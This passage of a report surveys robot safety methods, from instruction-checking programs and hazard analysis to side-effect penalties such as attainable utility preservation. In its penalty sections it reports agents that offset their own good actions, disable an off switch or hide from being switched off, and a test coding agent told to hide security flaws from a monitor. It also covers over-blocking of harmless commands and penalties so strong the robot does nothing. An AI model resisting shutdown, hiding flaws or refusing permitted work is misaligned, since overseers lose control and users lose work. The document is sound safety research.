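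Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. The test results are weak evidence for this. If each wind level had 20 flights, as the 9 m/s test did, one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether the retrained drone performed better.

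The paper states that the method offers no formal guarantee. It can miss rare failures, a simulation may leave out something that matters outdoors, and people still have to choose the phases. Testing every combination of disturbances would also be impractical, so testers have to focus on the ones that look most dangerous.

At the packing bench, the phases might be reaching, gripping, carrying and putting down. Blurring the camera image and varying how full the mug is would probably reveal a tendency to spill coffee. But no scale runs from a mug to an open box cutter or a bottle of drain cleaner the way one runs from light wind to strong wind, so somebody has to decide to put those objects in the simulation.

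### Checking an instruction when it arrives

A general-purpose robot gets new tasks after deployment, so it makes sense to repeat part of the hazard analysis for each instruction. Obi and colleagues built SafeGate to do this. A language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, information about the person the robot is serving, and the robot's abilities. It then fills in a matrix with three levels and four types of hazard.

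At the task level, the model considers only the action and the object, such as carrying a knife. At the environment level it adds the scene, and at the user level it adds the person, including anything important that nobody has told it. At each level it looks for these hazards:

- physical, such as burns and cuts
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational, such as a load the robot can't hold safely
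- consequential, such as an object left where someone will trip over it

SafeGate uses a fixed set of rules to make the decision. It rejects an instruction if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It refers the instruction to a person if critical information is missing, or if no human-written safety template covers a hazard that the model found. Otherwise it authorises the task and combines the relevant templates into a task safety contract.

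The contract contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. For the packing bench, it might require that no open blade lies in a bin, allow the gripper to release the cutter only when the blade is covered, and stop the robot if a hand comes near the blade. One program checks the robot's plan against the contract before the robot moves, and another checks each step as it happens.

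Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written commands involving manipulation, navigation and personal assistance. The comparison included two general language models with safety instructions and two existing safety programs, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands or plans against explicit rules.

| Method | Dangerous commands allowed, out of 100 | Harmless commands blocked, out of 83 | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
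|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Not possible |

SafeGate was the only method that stopped every dangerous command without blocking a large share of the harmless ones. SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so the matrix and rules probably account for much of its advantage over GPT-4o alone.

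SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge" when nobody has said what the bottle contains. The test treated asking for more information as the correct response, but SafeGate made its own decision on more than 70% of these commands. This is a concern for warehouse operators, because the robot may be guessing what is in a bottle. Obi and colleagues call this behavior selective and say that the program could resolve some commands by reasoning, but they accept that its referrals need more work.

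The team then ran 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home. Ten were dangerous because of a combination of harmless things, ten because of missing information, and ten because of what the robot would leave behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. However, a program that refused every task would also have blocked all 30. The tests on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

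No dangerous commands were allowed out of 100, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The team also wrote the first set of templates itself, and its synthetic commands may be tidier than what a hurried supervisor would say.

Two practical problems would remain at the packing bench. If the model recognises drain cleaner but has no template for corrosive liquids, SafeGate will stop and prompt the user to create one. This is much better than squeezing the bottle, but it requires a packer to do a safety engineer's work. The contract also requires a plan made of named steps, such as "pick up cutter" and "release cutter". A VLA may produce movements without listing such steps, so a separate program would have to recognise when a release was about to happen.

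*SafeLoop* (2026) describes a safety program that works directly with VLAs without changing them. It uses the robot's sensors to forecast hazards to people and objects, and can move the robot back to an earlier safe position. Moving back may prevent a collision, but it can't undo a spill. The developers tested the program with three VLAs, in simulation and on physical robots.

### What robot makers could borrow from self-driving cars

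Car companies usually specify an operational design domain for an automated car, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. Outside those conditions, the car has to hand over to a person or stop safely. The drone's wind limit of 4.5 metres per second is a simple restriction of this kind.

For the packing robot, the domain might be sealed, rigid objects under 2 kg at room temperature, with trained adults nearby. Sensors could check the weight and temperature, but not what a bottle contains. The warehouse could instead let the robot touch only items whose barcodes are on an approved list. If told to "clear the bench", it would then leave the mug, the old box cutter and any unlabelled bottle where they were. It could still pick up a leaking bottle, because a barcode identifies a product but not its condition.

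*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists two difficulties with limiting a robot to specified operating conditions. Developers have to show that they have described those conditions completely and correctly, and people reuse robots for jobs beyond their original safety limits.

The car industry also has a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for harm that occurs without any fault. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and applies when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a car's camera system fails to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known ones, and test for unknown ones. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard's activities run from specification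 and design to monitoring after the vehicles go into use.

Suppose the packing robot crushes a thin plastic bottle, even though no part has failed, because its policy grips the bottle as hard as the stiffer ones it trained on. Under the approach in ISO 21448, engineers would treat thin walls as a triggering condition and look for others, such as transparent surfaces, wet labels or liquid that shifts as the bottle tilts. They would deliberately test those conditions, then have people outside the project choose objects to look for conditions the team had missed. After delivery, the manufacturer would collect customers' reports of crushed and dropped items.

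This approach fits learned robots better than a search for broken parts, but it would be harder to apply to them than to cars. A car meets many strange situations, but its job is always to travel along a road without hitting anything. A general-purpose robot's job changes, and what counts as good performance changes with it. For example, a firm grip helps a robot carry a closed bottle upstairs, but the same grip could squeeze out the contents if the cap is off.

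### How the methods compare in practice

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they cite, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. They helped develop the method, so independent tests are important. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found a more modest benefit for safety-critical software. People using STPA were 12% more effective than those using FMEA and 21% more effective than those using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through the failures that could cause it. But STPA took an average of 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees, which contradicts the claim that it saves time.

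Studies of actual robots tend to combine methods rather than compare them. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed prototype that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They worked with radiographers, engineers, lawyers and people with spinal injuries. They used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to look for technical and procedural problems at each of eight stages, and then STPA to look for unsafe actions by the patient and the radiographer.

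Using SHARD, the team found problems such as an arm moving before the system had confirmed the patient's posture. With STPA, they found that a radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, and that a patient might move before the arms had returned to rest. They tightened existing requirements and added new ones, including a waiting period after each change of posture. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or misunderstandings rather than broken parts. Because the team deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA, the study can't show which method finds more hazards. It also didn't test whether the new requirements prevent injuries.

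A structured search can still improve on a meeting of experts. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) compared a workshop with a HAZOP for a robot that helps patients stand and walk. The HAZOP, which was based on diagrams of how people would use the robot, found every hazard from the workshop and some new ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the HAZOP because the safety analyst who carried it out had also taken part in the workshop.

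*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) applies two hazard analysis methods, SHARD and STPA, to a robot that helps people put on a jacket. It concludes that no existing technique covers all the risks of physical assistance in complex, unpredictable settings. Users differ in strength, movement and sensitivity to touch, and an emergency stop may hurt someone whose arm is halfway into a sleeve.

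Engineers assessing their first general-purpose robot will also have little relevant data or experience from earlier projects. Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, found that a large vehicle manufacturer based its failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) on such data and experience.

### Can language models write the hazard list?

A language model could draft in minutes the long lists that STPA requires. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the models' STPA entries were correct, and another that found the results unreliable without human help. Their own system gives a newer model the control diagram, losses and hazards, and they report high accuracy on existing STPA examples. An engineer still reviews the list, deletes mistakes and adds what is missing.

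A safety engineer needs to know what share of the hazards a model missed, as well as what share of its entries are correct. If a model lists ten of a hundred real hazards and nothing else, all its entries are correct, but it has missed 90% of the hazards. Measuring omissions requires a reliable list of hazards for comparison, and *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that the literature contains no structured dataset of STPA results. Even a list written by experts would include only the hazards they thought of.

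Models may be particularly weak at recognizing dangers that arise from combinations of conditions. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models were almost perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high and each stayed below its limit. All five, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. However, SafeGate with GPT-4o blocked all ten of its simulated combination hazards, perhaps because its matrix made the model consider the object, the scene and the person in turn.

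The software around the model can fail as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool built on a language model. The dangers it found included the tool sending out a report with unresolved errors and someone steering the analysis by tampering with the system description. A warehouse that relied on such a tool would need to include it in the control structure.

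### Hazards that nobody thinks of

An analyst can't write a constraint against a hazard they haven't thought of. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) raises this objection to HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, arguing that they are hard to apply to new and complex systems because they rely largely on human reasoning and knowledge of the field. Using a language model changes whose knowledge the analysis relies on, but the model can miss hazards too. Better training won't remove the problem either, since *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training process can cover every situation a robot may meet.

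One reply is that analysts can search more systematically. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for STPA scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. This should help when the analyst has listed the camera, the gripper and the packer but missed one way they could interact. It helps less when the diagram omits an object. A language model may help identify missing objects, despite its errors, because its training data covers far more objects than any packing team has handled. If someone asked it what people leave on benches, its answer would probably include drain cleaner.

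Computer simulations can also be used to search for accidents without a list of them. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* recommends simulating the whole workplace, and *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) adds simulated people whose behaviour is chosen to expose hazards. Such a search might show that a packer's hand gets trapped if they reach for the tape at the wrong moment, even if no engineer had thought of that sequence. But the search can find only dangers that the simulation models, so it would miss cuts from a cutter modelled as a smooth block.

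Broad rules can also help, because they cover hazards their writers didn't think of. A rule about exposed edges, written with only box cutters in mind, also applies to a broken mug. Most harmful side effects seem to be of foreseeable kinds, so a few dozen such rules might prevent a large share of them if the robot can tell when each rule applies. Either the policy or the program supervising it would have to recognise that a broken mug has an exposed edge, and either could get this wrong.

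Monitoring after delivery, as in ISO 21448, is the only one of these replies that doesn't require anyone to imagine the hazard beforehand. If packers report every blade they find in a bin, engineers can add a constraint before many people are hurt. But the hazard has to occur at least once, and it may injure the first person who reports it.

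## How do side-effect penalties and impact measures work?

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to prevent side effects without anyone having to anticipate them. They subtract a penalty from the robot's reward. The penalty grows with how much the robot changes its surroundings, or with how much it reduces what it could still do there. This has worked well in small simulated worlds, sometimes even with randomly generated goals. But every version compares the robot's effects with a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can make the robot behave worse than it would with no penalty.

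### Task reward minus a penalty

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is an early proposal of this kind. It addresses the concern that a very powerful AI might, for example, filter spam by shutting down the internet. The paper proposes having the AI maximise *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how much impact counts, instead of listing everything the AI must not do.

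*R* measures the difference between the future in which somebody switches the AI on and the future in which nobody does. One version uses millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities, but this version is too coarse for a packing bench, where a robot could easily soak a parcel and leave them all unchanged.

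Later researchers mostly apply the penalty after each action. In the form used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the robot's score for one step is:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *λ* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example at the packing bench |
|---|---|---|
| *s*ₜ | State: the condition of the robot and its surroundings at step *t* | A full mug stands beside the parcel |
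| *a*ₜ | The robot's action | Pull the parcel straight across the bench |
| *r* | Task reward for that action | Points for removing the parcel |
| *s*ₜ₊₁ | The state that follows | Coffee covers the parcel |
| *s*′ₜ₊₁ | Baseline: the state to compare it with | The mug is still upright |
| *d* | Impact measure: the size of the difference between the two | Depends on the formula |
| *λ* | Strength of the penalty (some papers write *β* or *μ*) | Chosen by the designer |

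A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible couldn't break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable *λ*, the penalty is large enough to stop the robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still break eggs for the larger reward of making an omelette.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the robot began work. But this baseline also penalizes the robot for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference. At the packing bench, the robot might keep the mug away from the packer to stop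 her drinking the coffee.

A second baseline is inaction from the start, the world as it would now be if the robot had never acted. The packer would have drunk her coffee anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot gets a reward for catching a jar that is rolling off the bench. The jar would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized for as long as the jar stays intact. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then dropping the jar, a fault called offsetting.

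*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the robot has caught the jar, doing nothing would leave it intact, so dropping it counts as a new change.

But stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break regardless of what the robot did in the last step, so the comparison shows no difference. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate one future where the robot takes the action and then does nothing more, and another where it does nothing from that moment on. If the robot puts an open box cutter in the supply bin, the two futures might differ only twenty minutes later, when the packer reaches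 in. The simulation would have to run that long and model her reaching into the bin.

Even with rollouts, the penalty can fail to give a robot a reason to prevent damage that its earlier action would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The paper therefore recommends going back to a baseline of inaction from the start.

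That choice brings back the risk of offsetting. Closing the door and dropping the jar both undo something the robot did, and people want only the first. A formula that measures distance from a baseline cannot distinguish the two unless it also includes some information about what people value.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so a robot driver judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such a driver might conclude that letting go of the wheel was the least disruptive choice. A humanoid that needs active control to stay upright has much the same problem.

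### Relative reachability

If a penalty measures deviation by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, a robot whose task requires one irreversible action has no reason to avoid others. Once breaking one vase has made returning impossible, breaking a hundred more doesn't increase the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, considers every state the robot might want to reach:

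*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the robot can get from *x* to *y*. If the outcome of each action is certain, *R*(*x*; *y*) equals *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps needed and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If the robot can never reach *y*, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 0.

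Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and, in the baseline, the robot could have the full mug on its tray in two steps. The reachability of that state is 0.9² = 0.81. If the robot moves the mug to a far shelf and now needs five steps, reachability falls to 0.59, which adds 0.22 to the sum. If it breaks the mug, reachability falls to 0, which adds 0.81. Breaking more objects usually makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

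This formula counts all states equally, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Computing the formula exactly also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which means a million values for a world with only 1,000 states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal has its own reward formula *R*ᵢ, and the robot learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could expect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the robot's reward becomes:

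*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Suppose there are two goals. Doing nothing would leave them worth 0.9 and 0.5, and spilling the coffee would leave them worth 0.3 and 0.5. The spill changes their total value by 0.6, and that total would be 1.4 if the robot did nothing, so the penalty is *λ* × 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43*λ*. Dividing by the total keeps *λ* comparable between settings with large and small rewards.

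The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer wants. A broken vase interferes with every goal that needs the vase intact, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals is therefore likely to preserve its ability to pursue the designer's goal, even if nobody has written that goal down.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had in mind a robot that expects someone to switch it off. Hiding would let the robot keep abilities it would otherwise lose, so a formula that counted only losses would not penalise it for hiding. But penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If the packing robot cleared a blocked walkway, it could reach more places than before and would be penalised for that.

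### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the robot to do something else afterwards. It gives a bonus for leaving future tasks possible, rather than a penalty for making them impossible. In a world without chance events, the bonus is:

*λ* · *D* · Σ *F*(*i*) · *γ*^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*′ᵢ)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is task *i*. The robot would need *n*ᵢ steps to complete that task from its present state and *n*′ᵢ steps from the baseline state. *D* is 1 − *γ* until the current task is over, and 1 once it is.

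Taking the larger of the two step counts prevents interference. Without the baseline, a robot in the sushi restaurant would earn a bonus for saving the dish, since some future task might involve sushi. In the baseline, the customer has eaten the sushi, so *n*′ᵢ is infinite and the bonus for that task is zero whatever the robot does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method avoids interference when each action has only one possible outcome, but not when outcomes depend on chance.

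The largest bonus the robot can earn for task *i* is *γ* to the power *n*′ᵢ, which the baseline fixes. The shortfall from that maximum is max(0, *γ*^*n*′ᵢ − *γ*^*n*ᵢ), the quantity that relative reachability penalises.

All these measures concern what the robot itself could still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-task method. If the arm bruises the packer's wrist, the robot can probably still do all its tasks as well as before, so the penalty may be close to zero.

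### Two routes across the packing bench

Suppose the robot can take the parcel off the bench by two routes. On the short route it earns 10 points but knocks over the mug, and on the long route it earns 8 and spills nothing. The designer chooses four auxiliary tasks: put the full mug on its tray, hand over a dry parcel, put the aerosol can in its rack, and put the cutter in its holder. The spill makes the first two impossible.

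If the penalty is *λ* times the share of auxiliary tasks lost, the short route scores 10 − 0.5*λ* and the long route scores 8. The robot takes the long route once *λ* exceeds 4.

Now suppose the designer had chosen four different tasks: put the can in its rack, put the cutter in its holder, fetch a roll of tape and return to the charger. The robot can do all of them in a puddle of coffee, so the spill costs nothing. The short route wins by 10 to 8 however large *λ* is. More generally, *λ* has to exceed 2 divided by the share of tasks that the spill makes impossible:

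| Auxiliary tasks | Share lost in the spill | Robot takes the long route if |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four need the coffee or a dry parcel | 1/2 | *λ* is above 4 |
| One of 20 does | 1/20 | *λ* is above 40 |
| None does | 0 | Never |

A very large *λ* can stop the robot from doing its job, because useful work also closes off options. Suppose the job includes taping the parcel shut, and the designer adds a fifth auxiliary task, putting another item into the open parcel. Taping the parcel shut rules out that task whichever route the robot takes. The short route then scores 10 − 0.6*λ*, the long route 8 − 0.2*λ*, and doing nothing 0. The robot takes the long route if *λ* is between 5 and 40. Above 40, it does nothing.

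The open cutter in the supply bin is harder to catch than the spill. The robot can still fetch the cutter from the bin and put it in its holder, so it can still do all four original tasks. A designer could add an auxiliary task such as "let the packer take tape from the bin without getting hurt", but would have to think of the danger first, as a hazard analyst would.

### Tests in gridworlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares, usually with only a few dozen states. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and the difficulty of returning to the baseline. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows the results for relative reachability with *γ* = 0.99.

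| Test | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's dish | Mostly passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase on a belt | Saving the vase, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

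On a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, the agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the belt test. In each test, using the wrong baseline reduced the score to 0. The simple penalty based on the difficulty of returning to the baseline state failed the box test with all three baselines, because moving the box in either direction was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

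Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. With a stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, AUP passed all five tests. The agent left a crate movable, didn't bump into a person, let itself be switched off, didn't put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and didn't block a pallet on its way to someone. Changing one design choice at a time brought back the expected faults. The agent put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start, and blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled its off switch. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and penalized absolute differences. As few as five random goals were enough for AUP to keep the crate movable.

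The gridworld test with the person provides little evidence about whether the penalty would prevent injuries. In that test, a person vanished when the agent touched them, which changed what the agent could do next. A robot that bruises a packer's wrist may not change what it can do next, because the packer stays where she is.

In the 2020 experiments, the exact future-task method with a baseline caused no side effects or interference in four of the five worlds. In the fifth, which had three boxes and three coins, it ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the same quantities could run in that world but was less reliable. It left an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus. The tests did not include the vase on the belt, so they don't show whether returning to the baseline of inaction from the start also brought back offsetting.

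### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife because they feared that methods tuned to small handmade worlds might not work elsewhere. SafeLife runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby are worth no points, so the agent has no direct reason to spare them.

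The benchmark scores side effects by comparing the green cells after an episode with those in a run where the agent did nothing. Because some levels contain random elements, it averages over 1,000 later steps of each run and calculates how far cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels for each type of task, each on a 26-by-26 grid.

Wainwright and Eckersley then tried a simple penalty of *λ* for every cell that differed from its starting state:

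| Task | *λ* | Task completed | Damage to green patterns, out of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static surroundings | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove patterns, static surroundings | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Remove patterns, surroundings that change at random | 0 | 76% | 28% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

The penalty made the agent somewhat safer in static surroundings, with a moderate loss of performance, but in changing surroundings it encouraged the agent to interfere. With *λ* at 0.5, disturbance to the randomly growing yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state. On a third kind of task, walking to the exit, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64% to under 7% and did not reduce the damage.

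AUP did considerably better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the reward for the auxiliary goal.

On building tasks with random growth, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an ordinary agent and caused 39% of the side effects. On an easy building task without random growth, it caused about 28% of the side effects. AUP helped less on two other tasks. It prevented only about a quarter of the side effects on an easy removal task, and on a more crowded building task it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. The simple starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than AUP on those two tasks, but it reduced the reward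 more.

These experiments also show how much the auxiliary goal matters. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned goal with a random combination of the agent's observations, their agent did no better than an ordinary one on the easy removal task. The same random goal cut side effects by 48% when the surroundings grew at random, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the formula. Raising *λ* too far made the agent stop moving. The main comparison scored agents on the levels they had trained on, so it is weaker evidence about how they would behave in unfamiliar places.

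### What researchers have tested since

Later work has mostly changed what the penalty measures or how an agent learns it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, so that what it learns can transfer to other tasks. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a simulated robot plans for the tasks it is likely to get next. In one example, a planner that considers only the current task puts a white block on the blue region and has to move it again for the next task. The anticipatory planner initially puts the block somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort. The study covered 32 block worlds, each with 100 sequences of ten tasks. Planning for likely future tasks makes the choice of auxiliary tasks less arbitrary, but requires someone to know roughly what the robot will do later.

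*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. In its gridworld, a large vat stands between the agent and its goal. An agent with no penalty nearly always smashed the vat to save time, while an agent with a penalty based on random goals, as in AUP, left it intact in 99.5% of episodes. When a person was trapped inside the vat, the agent with no penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. The agent with the penalty did so 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

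A general penalty on change assumes that the present state is mostly fine, as Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016. That assumption fails when someone needs help. Two papers from 2026 keep a baseline but measure harm or value instead of change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts *β* times the rate of harm compared with a reference action. It mentions early-stage patients for whom surgery may be worse than a milder treatment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call an agent's performance detrimental if deploying it leaves people worse off than not deploying it. Knocking over a vase is detrimental by this standard, but hardly catastrophic. Both approaches would let a robot break the vat, but someone has to define harm or value.

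### Learning the penalty from people

An operator can have people tell the robot which of its effects they dislike, instead of designing a general formula. In the method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the robot starts with no knowledge of its side effects. Feedback gives it a penalty proportional to how bad each effect is, and the robot learns to predict that penalty. It has to recognise the circumstances that lead to the penalty, but it doesn't need to understand why coffee on a parcel is bad, or even notice the coffee.

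This method replaces *λ* with a slack, set by the designer, which is the largest loss of expected task reward the robot may accept to avoid side effects. The robot first finds the best reward it could get, then picks the plan with the smallest learned penalty among those within the slack. At the packing bench, the best plan earns 10 and the long route, which is safe, earns 8, so the robot can take the long route only if the slack is at least 2. With a slack of 1, it spills the coffee however strongly the packer has objected.

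For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects. It is better suited to preventing scuffed walls and splashed pedestrians than cuts. An operator could presumably add fixed safety limits, so that slack affects only what the robot does within those limits.

Feedback also takes people's effort, and it can be biased or late. For example, the packer won't complain about the cutter until she finds it. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tries to learn more from each query by using several kinds of explicit and implicit feedback, and reports good results in four simulated settings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, suggest that people could make small changes to the surroundings instead. Adding the lid that the hazard analysis already required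 for the mug would be one such change.

### Setting *λ* from a target rate

Designers have usually chosen *λ* by trial and error in simulation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system is working. The operator chooses a target rate of violations, *α*, and after each action the program updates *λ*:

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η*(*ℓ*ₜ − *α*)

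In the simplest case, *ℓ*ₜ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't. The step size *η* sets how fast *λ* changes. With *η* = 0.1 and a target of 5%, each violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe actions offset one violation, so *λ* holds steady when one action in 20 causes a violation, which is the 5% target.

The penalty itself resembles AUP's, but any set of scores can replace the auxiliary goals, including ratings from smaller AI models. The program adds up how much each score differs between the proposed action and a designated safe one. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average violation rate after *T* actions:

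average rate ≤ *α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*T*

Here *λ*₀ is the starting value and *λ̄* is the value above which the system always chooses the safe action. The excess over the target can't keep growing because each violation beyond the target raises *λ*, and the violations stop once *λ* passes *λ̄*. The limit holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the system faces.

In text-based adventure games with ethical choices, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% led to actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestrained agent. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as the unrestrained one. A second test used 300 programming problems and a coding agent instructed to hide security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. With a 5% target, the program accepted flawed code 5.0% of the time, but the share of problems solved fell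 from 29.0% to 14.3%.

Even without the practical obstacles to running such a program on a physical robot, the guarantee could still allow many spills at the packing bench. Starting from *λ* = 0 with the settings above, the robot would take the short route until *λ* passed 4, spilling 43 mugs of coffee in the meantime. A step size of 1 would reduce that to five. After that, the rule would still tolerate a spill in one clearance out of 20, which may be acceptable for coffee but not for cuts. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs someone or something to report each violation, although a reporting delay with a known maximum only slows convergence.

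Calibration doesn't repair a poor choice of auxiliary tasks either. According to Overman and Bayati, *λ* is large enough when it reaches *B*/*κ*, where *B* is the most the system could gain by departing from the safe action and *κ* is the smallest penalty score of any action that causes a violation. For the two routes, *B* is 2 and *κ* is 0.5, which gives 4 again. If only one auxiliary task in 20 depends on the coffee, *B*/*κ* is 40. If none does, *κ* is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The program would keep raising *λ* after every spill, and the robot would keep taking the short route.

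## Can an impact measure run on a physical robot?

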